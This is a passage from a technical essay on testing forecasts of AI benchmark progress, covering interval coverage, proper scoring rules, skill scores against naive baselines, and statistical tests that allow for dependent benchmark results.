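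The two faults need different corrections. Shifting each forecast in the first set up by 0.9 standard deviations, the average gap in the table, would bring all ten records inside their intervals without widening them. A forecaster who looked only at coverage might instead widen the intervals by 22%. That would raise coverage to 90%, but the forecasts would still be too low, and the one remaining miss would still be above its interval.

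Interval width alone is a poor guide to coverage, as real forecasts show. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 AI models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions about events after the models' training cutoffs. Coverage ranged from 61.5% to 79.1%. Some models gave narrow intervals, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide ones and still covered only 68% of outcomes.

Counting the misses on each side of an interval is easy and should be routine. *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* does this for forecasts of deaths, comparing the counts with the expected 10% of outcomes on each side of an 80% interval and 2.5% on each side of a 95% interval. A U-shape, with too many outcomes in both tails, can come from pooling forecasts with opposite biases. If a forecaster is consistently too low on coding benchmarks and too high on mathematics, the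 pooled misses will fall on both sides and make the intervals look too narrow. Separate counts for the two subjects would reveal the biases.

### Correct coverage overall, wrong coverage in each part

Opposite faults can also cancel, leaving pooled coverage exactly right. Suppose a forecaster issues 50 intervals three months ahead and 50 intervals two years ahead, all at 90%. All of the first group and 40 of the second contain their outcomes. Overall coverage is 90%, but the short-range intervals are too wide (if they were calibrated, the chance of 50 hits in 50 would be 0.5%) and the long-range ones are too narrow (the chance of 40 or fewer hits would be 2.5%). Anyone planning two years ahead would see 20% of outcomes fall outside the intervals, twice the stated rate.

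Fitted trends are prone to this pattern because a trend break barely changes the record after three months but can put it far outside the forecast interval after two years. Epidemic forecasts show a mild version. In *Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States using internet search information*, 95% intervals for deaths in each state covered 91% of outcomes one week ahead and 89% two weeks ahead, and performance got worse at longer lead times.

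Coverage can differ just as much between kinds of question. In Qin and Andriushchenko's results, most models covered more than 80% of outcomes when the true answer was between 1 and 10. When it was above 100,000, most covered less than 65% and several covered less than half. Similarly, a forecasting method could do well on slow-moving, nearly saturated benchmarks and badly on new ones. If the old benchmarks supply most of the forecasts, the pooled coverage will still look fine.

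A flat PIT histogram doesn't rule this out either. Gneiting and colleagues simulated an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a forecaster hands each task at random to one of three students. One always forecasts half a standard deviation too high, another half a standard deviation too low, and the third centres the forecast correctly but makes it 30% too wide. Over 10,000 forecasts, the histogram was almost flat and the 90% intervals covered 89.5% of outcomes. But each biased student's intervals cover about 86% of outcomes and the third student's cover about 97%, so none of them is calibrated.

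Forecast errors from different periods can also cancel out in a PIT histogram. Diebold and colleagues simulated a series with calm and turbulent periods and used the same distribution for all 4,000 forecasts. The PIT histogram was nearly flat, as it would be for calibrated forecasts. But the forecasts were too narrow in turbulent periods and too wide in calm ones, so extreme PIT values came in clusters. A plot of the autocorrelation of the PIT values' squared deviations from their mean clearly showed this clustering.

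The stricter requirement, which statisticians call conditional coverage, is that the intervals should contain 90% of outcomes in any group that one could have picked out when making the forecasts. A tester can check this by reporting hits separately for each lead time, benchmark type and period. The tester should choose the groups in advance, because with ten independent groups and a 5% significance threshold, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a 40% chance of failing in at least one.

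### The tests on 5,136 wind forecasts

Wind forecasting shows what these tests can do with plenty of data. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting the average wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. From May to November 2003, each method produced 5,136 forecasts. The persistence method takes the latest wind speed and adds the spread of its 19 most recent errors. The autoregressive method fits a daily cycle and a statistical model of how the wind carries over from hour to hour, with normally distributed errors. The regime-switching space-time method combines meteorological knowledge with statistics. The table gives each method's coverage and an approximate value of Kupiec's statistic, calculated from the published percentages.

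| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Kupiec's statistic | Coverage of 90% intervals | Kupiec's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 1.7 | 89.2% | 3.6 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 65 | 90.4% | 0.9 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 3.0 | 88.4% | 14 |

The autoregressive method looks best if judged only on its 90% intervals, but its 50% intervals are clearly too wide. They covered 55.6% of the 5,136 outcomes, and the test statistic of 65 is far above the threshold of 3.84, even allowing for some dependence between neighbouring hours. With only ten forecasts, that coverage would be indistinguishable from 50%. Too many outcomes fell in the middle of the distribution while the right number fell in the tails, so the normal curve was probably the wrong shape for the errors.

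The regime-switching method's 90% intervals also fail the test, but their coverage is only 1.6 percentage points too low. That is about one extra miss in every 60 forecasts, which few users would notice. In a sample this large, a tester needs to look at the size of a fault as well as whether the test detects it.

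## Scoring rules that reward calibration and narrow intervals

Forecasters can pass a coverage test for 90% intervals by giving nine ranges of 0% to 100% and a tenth that is sure to miss. Collecting more forecasts of the same kind would not expose the trick.

Checking the average width as well does not fully solve the problem. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) simulates a series in which the next value is much harder to predict at some moments than at others. It compares three ways of issuing 95% intervals, with 100,000 intervals from each: the true percentiles at each moment, one fixed range used every time, and a rule that minimizes average width while keeping 95% coverage. The last column of the table gives the interval score, a penalty that combines width and misses.

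| Intervals | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True percentiles | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Fixed range | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The interval score correctly ranks the true percentiles first, whereas coverage and width alone would favor the last method. That method's intervals shrink to a single point when the next value is hardest to predict. These intervals are certain to miss, but covering those values would take a lot of width, and the method makes up the lost coverage when prediction is easier. A benchmark forecaster could do the same by giving single-point forecasts for new, unpredictable benchmarks and wide ranges for saturated ones.

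### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work treats them as penalties, so that lower is better. In that convention, scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of a software package, calls a rule $S$ proper if, when the outcome $Y$ follows the distribution $G$,

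$$E\,S(G,Y)\le E\,S(F,Y)\quad\text{for every forecast }F.$$

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes $G$ expects the lowest penalty from publishing $G$. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty.

The simplest case is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the record will pass 80% by June. Let $Y$ be 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Brier score is $(q-Y)^2$, where $q$ is the published probability. If the forecaster really believes the probability is $p$, the expected penalty is

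$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the squared term is zero only when $q=p$. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score only by reporting honestly, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

The absolute error $|q-Y|$ is improper because a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.42 from publishing 70% but only 0.30 from publishing 100%.

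Gneiting and Raftery compared proper and improper scoring rules on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the runs suggested, so the forecasts were overconfident. For each rule, they found the factor by which to multiply the spread to get the best average score. Four proper rules gave factors between 1.62 and 2.41. An improper rule, which scored each forecast by the probability it gave to values within one millibar of the outcome, gave a factor of 0.02. Using that factor would have made forecasts that were already too narrow fifty times narrower. Judging a benchmark forecast by the probability it gave to scores within a point of the record also rewards forecasts that are too narrow.

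### Quantile loss and the interval score

Benchmark forecasters usually publish percentiles. If $r$ is the forecast of the $\tau$-quantile (the 95th percentile has $\tau=0.95$), the quantile loss is

$$\rho_\tau(r,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-r)&\text{if }y\ge r\\(1-\tau)(r-y)&\text{if }y<r\end{cases}$$

For a 95th percentile, each point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast costs 0.95, and each point by which it falls short costs 0.05. To see that this is proper, raise $r$ slightly. The expected penalty changes at the rate

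$$(1-\tau)F(r)-\tau\,(1-F(r))=F(r)-\tau,$$

where $F(r)$ is the probability of an outcome at or below $r$. Raising $r$ helps while $F(r)$ is below $\tau$ and hurts once it is above, so the expected penalty is lowest at the true quantile.

The interval score applies this to both ends of a central interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal level $1-\alpha$:

$$IS_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac2\alpha(l-y)\,\mathbf 1\{y<l\}+\frac2\alpha(y-u)\,\mathbf 1\{y>u\}$$

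The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The score equals $2/\alpha$ times the sum of the quantile losses at the two ends, so it is proper too. For a 90% interval, $2/\alpha$ is 20. Raising the upper end by one point always adds one point to the score for width, and removes 20 points of penalty if the outcome lies above the new end. These effects balance on average when the chance of such an outcome is 5%, so forecasters get the best expected score by placing the upper end at the 95th percentile of what they believe.

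Under this score, the trick with ten intervals does badly. The nine ranges of 0% to 100% each receive a penalty of 100. If the tenth is a pinpoint forecast that misses by 30 percentage points, its penalty is 600, and the average is 150. A forecaster whose intervals are ten percentage points wide, with one miss by three percentage points, averages 16. Giving 0% to 100% all ten times would average 100, which is still better than the trick.

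The score also distinguishes between forecasts with the same coverage. In the backtest of the invented benchmark, both intervals issued at half-year 6 contained the outcome, but the one fitted to all six records scored 14.9, while the wider one fitted to the latest five scored 19.7.

### Scores for whole distributions

If a forecaster publishes a median $m$ and $K$ intervals, the weighted interval score, which epidemiologists often use, combines them:

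$$WIS=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

This is twice the average quantile loss over all the published percentiles.

With ever more evenly spaced percentiles, it approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies to a full distribution $F$:

$$CRPS(F,y)=\int\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2dx=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$$

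Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The integral adds up Brier scores for the question "Will the result be at most $x$?" over every threshold $x$. The CRPS is in the same unit as the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number, so one can compare point forecasts with full distributions. Among the ten invented normal forecasts in the previous section, the forecast for benchmark A (centre 40%, standard deviation 4, record 42%) has a CRPS of 1.3 points, and the forecast for benchmark G (centre 25%, standard deviation 5, record 36%) has a CRPS of 8.2 points.

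The logarithmic score is $-\ln f(y)$, where $f$ is the forecast's probability density and $y$ is the outcome. It depends only on the density at the outcome, not on how much probability the forecast put nearby. It also penalizes surprising outcomes much more heavily than the CRPS does. For a normal forecast, moving the outcome from two to four standard deviations from the mean multiplies the CRPS by 2.4, but quadruples the part of the logarithmic score that depends on that distance. If the forecast gave the outcome zero density, the penalty is infinite.

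Forecasters can exploit a density-based score if only certain results are possible. For example, a single run on the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier could produce only 49 scores. A forecaster could make the logarithmic score as good as they liked by concentrating density in narrow spikes at those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a forecasting competition in 2005. Scoring the probabilities of the 49 results instead of the density avoids the problem, as does using the CRPS.

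Proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasts differently because they weight errors differently. For a yes-or-no forecast, the logarithmic score gives more weight than the Brier score to errors near 0% and 100%. Nguyen and Fithian therefore compared ways of estimating time horizons on 12 metrics, using tasks held out of the fit. A version of METR's method with one slope shared by all systems beat the original on 11 metrics, but the original did better on the other one.

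### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra's January forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours and a 60% interval of about 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the figure because recent growth might have been faster.

By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

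Suppose the outcome were 100 hours. For a 60% interval, $\alpha=0.4$ and $2/\alpha=5$, so the interval score is

$$(40-15)+5\,(100-40)=325\text{ hours}.$$

In doublings, the score is

$$\log_2\frac{40}{15}+5\log_2\frac{100}{40}=1.4+6.6=8.0.$$

Including the median gives a weighted interval score of 69 hours, or 1.8 doublings. A 60% interval of 10 to 120 hours would have scored only 110 hours, or 3.6 doublings. The table compares the two intervals for several possible outcomes.

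| Outcome | 15–40 hours, scored in hours | In doublings | 10–120 hours, scored in hours | In doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 50 | 4.3 | 110 | 3.6 |
| 40 hours | 25 | 1.4 | 110 | 3.6 |
| 50 hours | 75 | 3.0 | 110 | 3.6 |
| 100 hours | 325 | 8.0 | 110 | 3.6 |

The wider interval would score better at 100 hours, but that does not make it the better forecast to have published in January. If Cotra's percentiles had been right and the logarithm of the horizon were normally distributed, the 15–40 interval would score 2.4 doublings on average and the 10–120 interval 3.7.

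The forecast resolves on 31 December, so the outcome is not yet known. If the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra on METR's newest tasks means a horizon of 40 hours, the January interval just contains the current record and scores 25 hours, or 1.4 doublings. If the horizon were 50 hours, the January interval would miss it but still score better than the 10–120 interval on both scales.

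A late surprise is possible. At Faisal's doubling time of about 3.6 months, one more month of progress would turn 40 hours into 48. But METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a system, so one released just before the new year would probably come too late.

Any final score will be rough. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which could change the interval score by up to six doublings. The January forecast also treated its upper end as a guess at the true horizon, since METR might not be able to measure a value that long precisely. So far, the interval looks much better than it did in March, and the guess of more than 100 hours looks high.

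A tester should score the January forecast as Cotra issued it and treat the March guess as a separate forecast with a shorter lead time. If a revision replaced the original, forecasters could avoid being scored on their worst misses by revising just before the outcome. The March guess has no interval, so a tester can record only whether the horizon exceeded 100 hours.

### Raw, logit or logarithmic scale

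Scoring in hours and scoring in doublings are both proper. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the quantile loss remains proper if one applies the same increasing function to the forecast and the outcome. Taking logarithms or logits therefore gives forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs, but it can change which forecast scores better. If progress had stalled at 10 hours, Cotra's interval would have scored better than the 10–120 interval in hours but worse in doublings.

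Results can differ even more between percentages and logits. Suppose two forecasters give 90% intervals for the record scores on the same two benchmarks, and the records turn out to be 97% and 63%.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for the benchmark that reached 97% | 90–95% | 92–98% |
| Interval for the benchmark that reached 63% | 55–65% | 50–60% |
| Average score in percentage points | 27.5 | 38.0 |
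| Average score in logits | 5.9 | 2.2 |

Each forecaster has one hit and one miss. The first misses by two percentage points, between 95% and 97%, and the second by three, between 60% and 63%. The second miss is larger in percentage points, but the first is four times as large on the logit scale, so the ranking reverses.

The scale also determines how much each forecast affects an average score. If the true horizon is twice the upper end of the interval, the penalty for the miss in doublings is the same for a one-hour forecast as for a 50-hour one. In hours, the penalty is 50 times larger for the 50-hour forecast, so an average over several years would depend almost entirely on the latest forecasts.

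No single scale is clearly correct. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning one on which each extra unit always represents the same improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. This applies to time horizons too, since Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings were much easier for AI systems than others.

A sensible default is to score forecasts on the scale the forecaster used to fit the trend, choosing it before the outcome is known, and to report the score on a second scale as well. If the two scales give different rankings, the tester should say so instead of declaring a winner. The logit scale also needs a rule for results of exactly 0% or 100%, where the logit is infinite.

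Changing the scale never alters a ranking by the logarithmic score because, for a given outcome, it adds the same amount to every forecaster's score. Coverage and PIT values do not change.

### Naive baselines and skill

An interval score of 1.4 doublings means little on its own, because some outcomes are easier to predict than others. A forecaster who sticks to saturated benchmarks will get low penalties without much insight. Average scores are directly comparable only if the forecasters answered exactly the same questions, as Gneiting and Raftery stress. A naive baseline can always answer the same questions, and the skill score measures the improvement over it:

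$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{average penalty of the forecaster}}{\text{average penalty of the baseline}}$$

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, matching the baseline gives 0, and doing worse gives a negative number.

Meteorologists usually use the local historical distribution, such as all past temperatures on 4 July, as their baseline. That would be far too easy to beat on a benchmark, where the best score never falls. Two better baselines are no change and a repeat of the previous year's gain. The table applies both to the invented benchmark, with the gain measured in logits.

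| Forecast made at | Record a year later | Fitted line | Last year's gain repeated | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-year 5 | 55.0% | 57.0% | 52.5% | 37.8% |
| Half-year 6 | 66.8% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| Average error, in points | | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.8 |

The regression line's skill is 0.85 against the no-change baseline and 0.56 against the repeated-gain baseline. The first figure mostly reflects the rise in the record, which was predictable without a regression. On a nearly saturated benchmark, though, the no-change baseline can be the harder one to beat.

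The choice of baseline matters for Cotra's forecast too. The record in January was 4 hours 49 minutes. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth would have taken the record to 48 hours by the end of the year, threefold growth to 14, and two doublings to 19. If the outcome were 40 hours, Cotra's median would be off by 0.7 doublings. That is a smaller error than the 19-hour baseline (1.1 doublings) or no change (3.1), but a larger one than the tenfold baseline (0.3). A tester who chose the baseline after seeing the outcome could therefore decide whether the forecast appeared skilful.

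Scoring intervals also requires an interval for the baseline. A range centred on 19 hours and as wide as Cotra's, in doublings, runs from about 12 to 31 hours. With an outcome of 40 hours, this baseline interval scores 3.1 and Cotra's scores 1.4, so Cotra's skill is 0.55. With an outcome of 12 hours, Cotra's skill would have been about −1.1.

*FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) combines these measures in a test of AI models on stock returns. It reports coverage and interval scores for 80% intervals, and skill scores for forecasts of whether a share will rise. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a Brier score of 0.106, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%, giving a skill score of 0.58. This result comes from three forecasts on one morning, so it illustrates the calculation but is very weak evidence about the model.

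Skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by reporting a forecast that differs from what they believe. For the Brier score, this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. With only a few forecasts, it's safer to rank forecasters by their average penalties and give the baseline's penalty alongside.

### Date forecasts before the threshold is reached

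A forecast of when the record will pass 90% may take years to resolve, but part of it becomes testable every day. If the forecaster gave a 30% chance of passing by today, that is a yes-or-no forecast with a known answer. Gneiting and Raftery describe a general score that adds up penalties over any chosen set of thresholds. Applying it with the Brier score to the dates that have already passed gives

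$$S_c=\int_0^c\big(F(t)-\mathbf 1\{T\le t\}\big)^2dt$$

where $F(t)$ is the forecast probability of reaching the threshold by time $t$, $T$ is the actual time, and $c$ is the scoring date.

Suppose one forecaster spreads the probability evenly over the next 24 months and another over the next 48. A tester scores both after 12 months.

| What happened | Even over 24 months | Even over 48 months |
|---|---|---|
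| Threshold not reached by month 12 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Threshold reached in month 6 | 2.50 | 4.00 |

The logarithmic score also works. If the threshold has been reached, the penalty is $-\ln f(T)$. Otherwise it is $-\ln(1-F(c))$, where $1-F(c)$ is the probability the forecaster gave to a date later than $c$. If the threshold has not been reached by month 12, the two forecasters get penalties of 0.69 and 0.29.

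The tester has to fix the scoring date in advance, because scoring only the thresholds already reached would favour forecasters who expected early dates.

An early score does not measure the part of the forecast that is still in the future. A forecaster who put all the probability on 2030 and one who said "never" would both have a perfect score today.

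## How much evidence there is when trend points are few and dependent

A backtest can easily produce a hundred intervals, but most of the tests described earlier assume that outcomes are independent. How much evidence those intervals provide depends on how strongly benchmark results are correlated.

### Why benchmark results move together

The points are dependent partly because a record is a running maximum. If it rises in February and not again until September, the seven monthly outcomes from February to August are identical. An inflated score also stays in the series until some system beats it.

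A strong new model usually sets records on several benchmarks at once. *One Capability or Many?* covers the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores.

These figures overstate the problem for a forecaster, because newer models do better on everything and a fitted trend already allows for that. The forecaster needs to know whether the forecast errors are correlated. The same paper partly checks this by also removing the part of each score that release date predicts. The leading factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks then fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to about 60%. Most of the common movement therefore remained, though some of it only reflects the difference between large and small models released at the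 same time.

Some pairs of benchmarks may be much less dependent than others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro. Some of its correlations are based on as few as five models, so this one could be due to chance.

Developers also adopt each other's methods quickly. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, from several companies, were within about 0.2 capability units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. They also extrapolated the trend from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out, and the result was slightly too low for the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier in that year was a reasoning model. Someone who forecast 30 benchmarks that September would probably have been too low on most of them for the same reason.

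Measurement adds a further link, since most of the results in Costa's audit came from a single programme.

### Overlapping forecast periods

Suppose a tester issues a forecast every month for two years, each for one year ahead. These 24 forecasts provide less evidence than 24 independent ones would, because their periods overlap. The January and February forecasts share eleven of their twelve months, so a surprise in June affects both. At most two of the 24 periods can be chosen without any overlap, such as those starting in the first and thirteenth months.

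The loss of information is easy to calculate if progress consists of independent monthly surprises around a known trend. Two forecasts made $k$ months apart then have errors with a correlation of $1-k/12$, falling to zero after a year. For estimating the average error, the 24 forecasts are worth

$$\frac{24}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{11}\left(1-\frac{k}{24}\right)\left(1-\frac{k}{12}\right)}=2.4$$

independent ones. Issuing forecasts every week instead would multiply the rows in the table by four and add almost nothing.

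Research on technology costs has the same problem on a larger scale. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took yearly prices for 53 technologies and made every possible forecast, basing each on the previous five yearly changes. A series of $T$ years yields $(T-6)(T-5)/2$ forecasts, and the 53 series together yield 8,212. The 79-year series for American milk alone yields 2,701, a third of the total. Giving each technology equal weight did not change their results qualitatively. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), which follows the same procedure, also warns that the errors within one technology are not independent.

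Farmer and Lafond kept all the forecasts and simulated the dependence. For each technology, they generated an artificial price series of the same length from their model, ran the entire backtest on it, and recorded the errors. They repeated this thousands of times to see how much a correct model's results would vary when forecasts overlap. The simplest version of their model failed even this more lenient test. A benchmark tester can use the same procedure, but should generate the artificial benchmarks together, with shared surprises, because simulating each one separately would reproduce the overlap in time but omit the dependence between benchmarks.

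### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the dependent ones. Let $n$ hit indicators (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss) each have probability $c$ of being a hit, and let every pair have correlation $r$. The variance of the observed coverage is

$$\frac{c(1-c)}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big)$$

and the effective sample size is therefore

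$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With 20 intervals and $r=0.5$, the effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. The standard error of the coverage of calibrated 90% intervals is then 21.7 percentage points, compared with 6.7 if the intervals were independent. Adding more equally correlated intervals hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 2 here.

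Even a small correlation matters when $n$ is large. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, a text on how banks should check their estimated probabilities of default (PDs), gives an example in which a bank forecasts that 1% of its 1,000 borrowers will default, and 19 do. If defaults are independent, the chance of 19 or more is 0.7%, and the forecast looks clearly too optimistic. But if a shared economic factor gives the borrowers' fortunes a correlation of just 5%, the chance is 11.1%, which is too high to reject the forecast.

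The correlation in that example is between the borrowers' underlying fortunes, and it is higher than $r$, the correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes. Similarly, if two normally distributed forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5, the hits and misses of their 90% intervals have a correlation of only about 0.16, because an error can be fairly large without causing a miss. The errors would need a correlation of about 0.85 for the hits to have a correlation of 0.5. The figure of 1.9 effective forecasts is therefore pessimistic. With errors correlated at 0.5, 20 intervals count as about five independent ones.

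### What 20 intervals can detect

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a fault that exists. Suppose a tester has 20 independent 90% intervals and rejects the claim of 90% coverage if 15 or fewer contain the outcome. A calibrated forecaster would fail this test 4% of the time. A forecaster whose intervals cover 70% of outcomes would fail 76% of the time, and one whose intervals cover 80% would fail 37% of the time. So even when forecasts are independent, 20 of them reliably reveal only large faults.

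A small simulation shows what dependence does to these figures:

1. Draw a random shock $X$ that several forecasts share, and a separate shock $\xi_i$ for each forecast, all from a standard normal distribution.
2. Set each forecast error to $Z_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,X+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_i$, which gives any two forecasts with the same $X$ a correlation of $\rho$.
3. Count a miss when $Z_i$ is more than 1.645 from zero, for intervals that truly cover 90%, or more than 1.036, for intervals that are labelled 90% but cover 70%.
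4. Add up the misses among the 20 forecasts and repeat many thousands of times.

The table gives the results for $\rho=0.5$. In the middle row, the 20 forecasts come in four generations of five, and each generation has its own shock. In the last row, all 20 share one shock.

| Errors | False alarms if the tester rejects at 15 hits or fewer | Cutoff that brings false alarms back to about 4% | Chance of catching 70% coverage at that cutoff |
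|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 15 hits or fewer | 76% |
| Four generations of five | 9% | 14 or fewer | 55% |
| One shock for all 20 | 13% | 11 or fewer | 22% |

With one shared shock, a calibrated forecaster fails the usual test three times as often as intended. Correcting the cutoff restores the intended failure rate, but a forecaster with only 70% coverage then passes almost four times in five.

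The design comes from credit risk. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, used the same kind of shared shock to set limits on loan defaults. For 1,000 loans with a forecast default rate of 1%, the 95% limit is 15 defaults under independence, 24 or 25 with a correlation of 0.05, and about 40 with a correlation of 0.2. The limit depends heavily on the correlation, and Tasche acknowledged that the right value was not obvious. He suggested, as one option, leaving the choice to national supervisors.

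Benchmark testers are in a worse position because they have only a handful of generations from which to estimate $\rho$, so they should report the result under several values. Five misses in 20 would have a probability of 4% under independence, 9% with four separate generations and 13% with a single shock. A reader who thinks AI developers' results mostly rise and fall together can use the 13% figure.

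### Clustering by model generation

The tester can group the forecasts into clusters and estimate from the data how much the clusters vary, instead of assuming a correlation. For benchmarks, a natural cluster is all the forecasts whose outcomes were decided by one generation of models, meaning one wave of releases. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that this approach allows any pattern of dependence within a cluster, but requires that the clusters be independent of each other and that the tester know which cluster each forecast belongs to.

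The simplest form of the test treats each generation's miss rate as a single observation. Suppose there are four generations with five forecasts each, and 5 of the 20 forecasts miss. The average miss rate is then 25%, instead of the nominal 10%.

| | Misses per generation | Standard error of the miss rate | Chance of so high a rate if the intervals are calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 5 points | 3% |
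| Concentrated | 0, 0, 1, 4 | 19 points | 24% |

The chances come from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Both rows have the same number of hits, so an ordinary binomial test would give 4% for each. Clustering by generation distinguishes a forecaster who misses a little too often in every generation from one who had a single bad generation.

With so few clusters, these probabilities are rough. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that cluster-based tests can reject far more often than they should in small samples. A simulation in the text on default probabilities applied a similar test to five yearly default rates. When the forecast of 2% was right, a test meant to reject it 1% of the time did so 2% of the time. When the true rate was 2.5%, the test rejected the 2% forecast in only 20% of cases.

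Generations may not be independent either. Reasoning models arrived in one generation, but every later generation has used the method too, so a forecaster who failed to foresee it could keep erring in the same direction. Treating all the generations that use it as one cluster would be more accurate, but it might leave the tester with only two clusters, one from before the change and one from after.

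### The block bootstrap

The ordinary bootstrap resamples single observations, which destroys the dependence between them. A block bootstrap draws whole runs of consecutive forecasts and a cluster bootstrap draws whole generations, so both keep the dependence within each run or generation. MacKinnon and colleagues find that bootstrap tests are often more reliable than the standard formulas for clustered data.

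The block bootstrap needs many blocks, and each must be at least as long as the lead time. Three years of outcomes for one-year forecasts therefore give at most three blocks. Drawing three blocks with replacement can produce only ten different combinations, however many resamples are drawn. If none of the blocks contains a miss, every resample has 100% coverage, and the bootstrap estimate of uncertainty is zero.

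### Comparing two forecasters

A tester often wants to know whether one forecaster is better than another, or better than a naive baseline. If both answered the same questions, the tester can take the difference $d_t$ between their penalties on each. Many surprises raise both penalties and partly cancel in the difference, so comparing forecasters can take less data than judging their calibration.

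The standard tool is the Diebold–Mariano test, from economics. It divides the average difference by its standard error, with an allowance for correlation between neighbouring forecasts:

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/n}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated long-run variance of $d_t$. In large samples, a calculated value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) lists the conditions. The differences must behave in the same way throughout the period, and their correlation must die out quickly. A trend break can violate both.

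*ForeComp* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, reports that the usual version can find differences that aren't there substantially too often in short samples. One remedy, which Harvey and colleagues published in 1997, multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

where $h$ is the number of forecast steps to the outcome, and compares the result with a t distribution. For ten half-yearly forecasts looking a year ahead, $n=10$ and $h=2$, and the factor is 0.85. A statistic of 2.2 becomes 1.87. The threshold from the t distribution is 2.26, so a result that looked significant no longer is. For 24 monthly forecasts looking a year ahead, the factor is 0.52, and the statistic is cut nearly in half.

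Newer "fixed-smoothing" methods also account for the uncertainty in $\hat\sigma^2$. One of them estimates the variance from the $m$ slowest cycles in the series and uses a t distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. With $m=2$, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.78. In *ForeComp*'s simulations, these methods gave far fewer false alarms and remained competitive at finding real differences. Even with these methods, ten forecasts will usually be too few to detect a small advantage over a baseline.

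### Pooling across benchmarks

Three or four outcomes per benchmark are too few to judge each benchmark's calibration separately. A hierarchical model estimates all the benchmarks together and pulls each one's estimated coverage towards the average. For example, suppose typical coverage across the other benchmarks is 90%, and the model gives this figure the same weight as ten forecasts. A new benchmark with two hits in four forecasts then gets an estimate of (9 + 2)/(10 + 4), or 79%, instead of 50%.

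Pooling works well for quantities that short series can't determine on their own. Farmer and Lafond needed to know how strongly an unexpected change in a technology's cost one year carried over into the next. Their estimates for individual technologies varied widely, so they used a single value for all 53, which introduced some error for each but left much less noise. The single slope for all AI systems that did well in Nguyen and Fithian's comparison is another example of pooling.

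The danger is to treat every benchmark as a new experiment. A model for the chance that the interval for benchmark $b$ misses in period $t$ should include a term for each:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{miss}_{b,t})}{1-P(\text{miss}_{b,t})}=\mu+u_b+v_t$$

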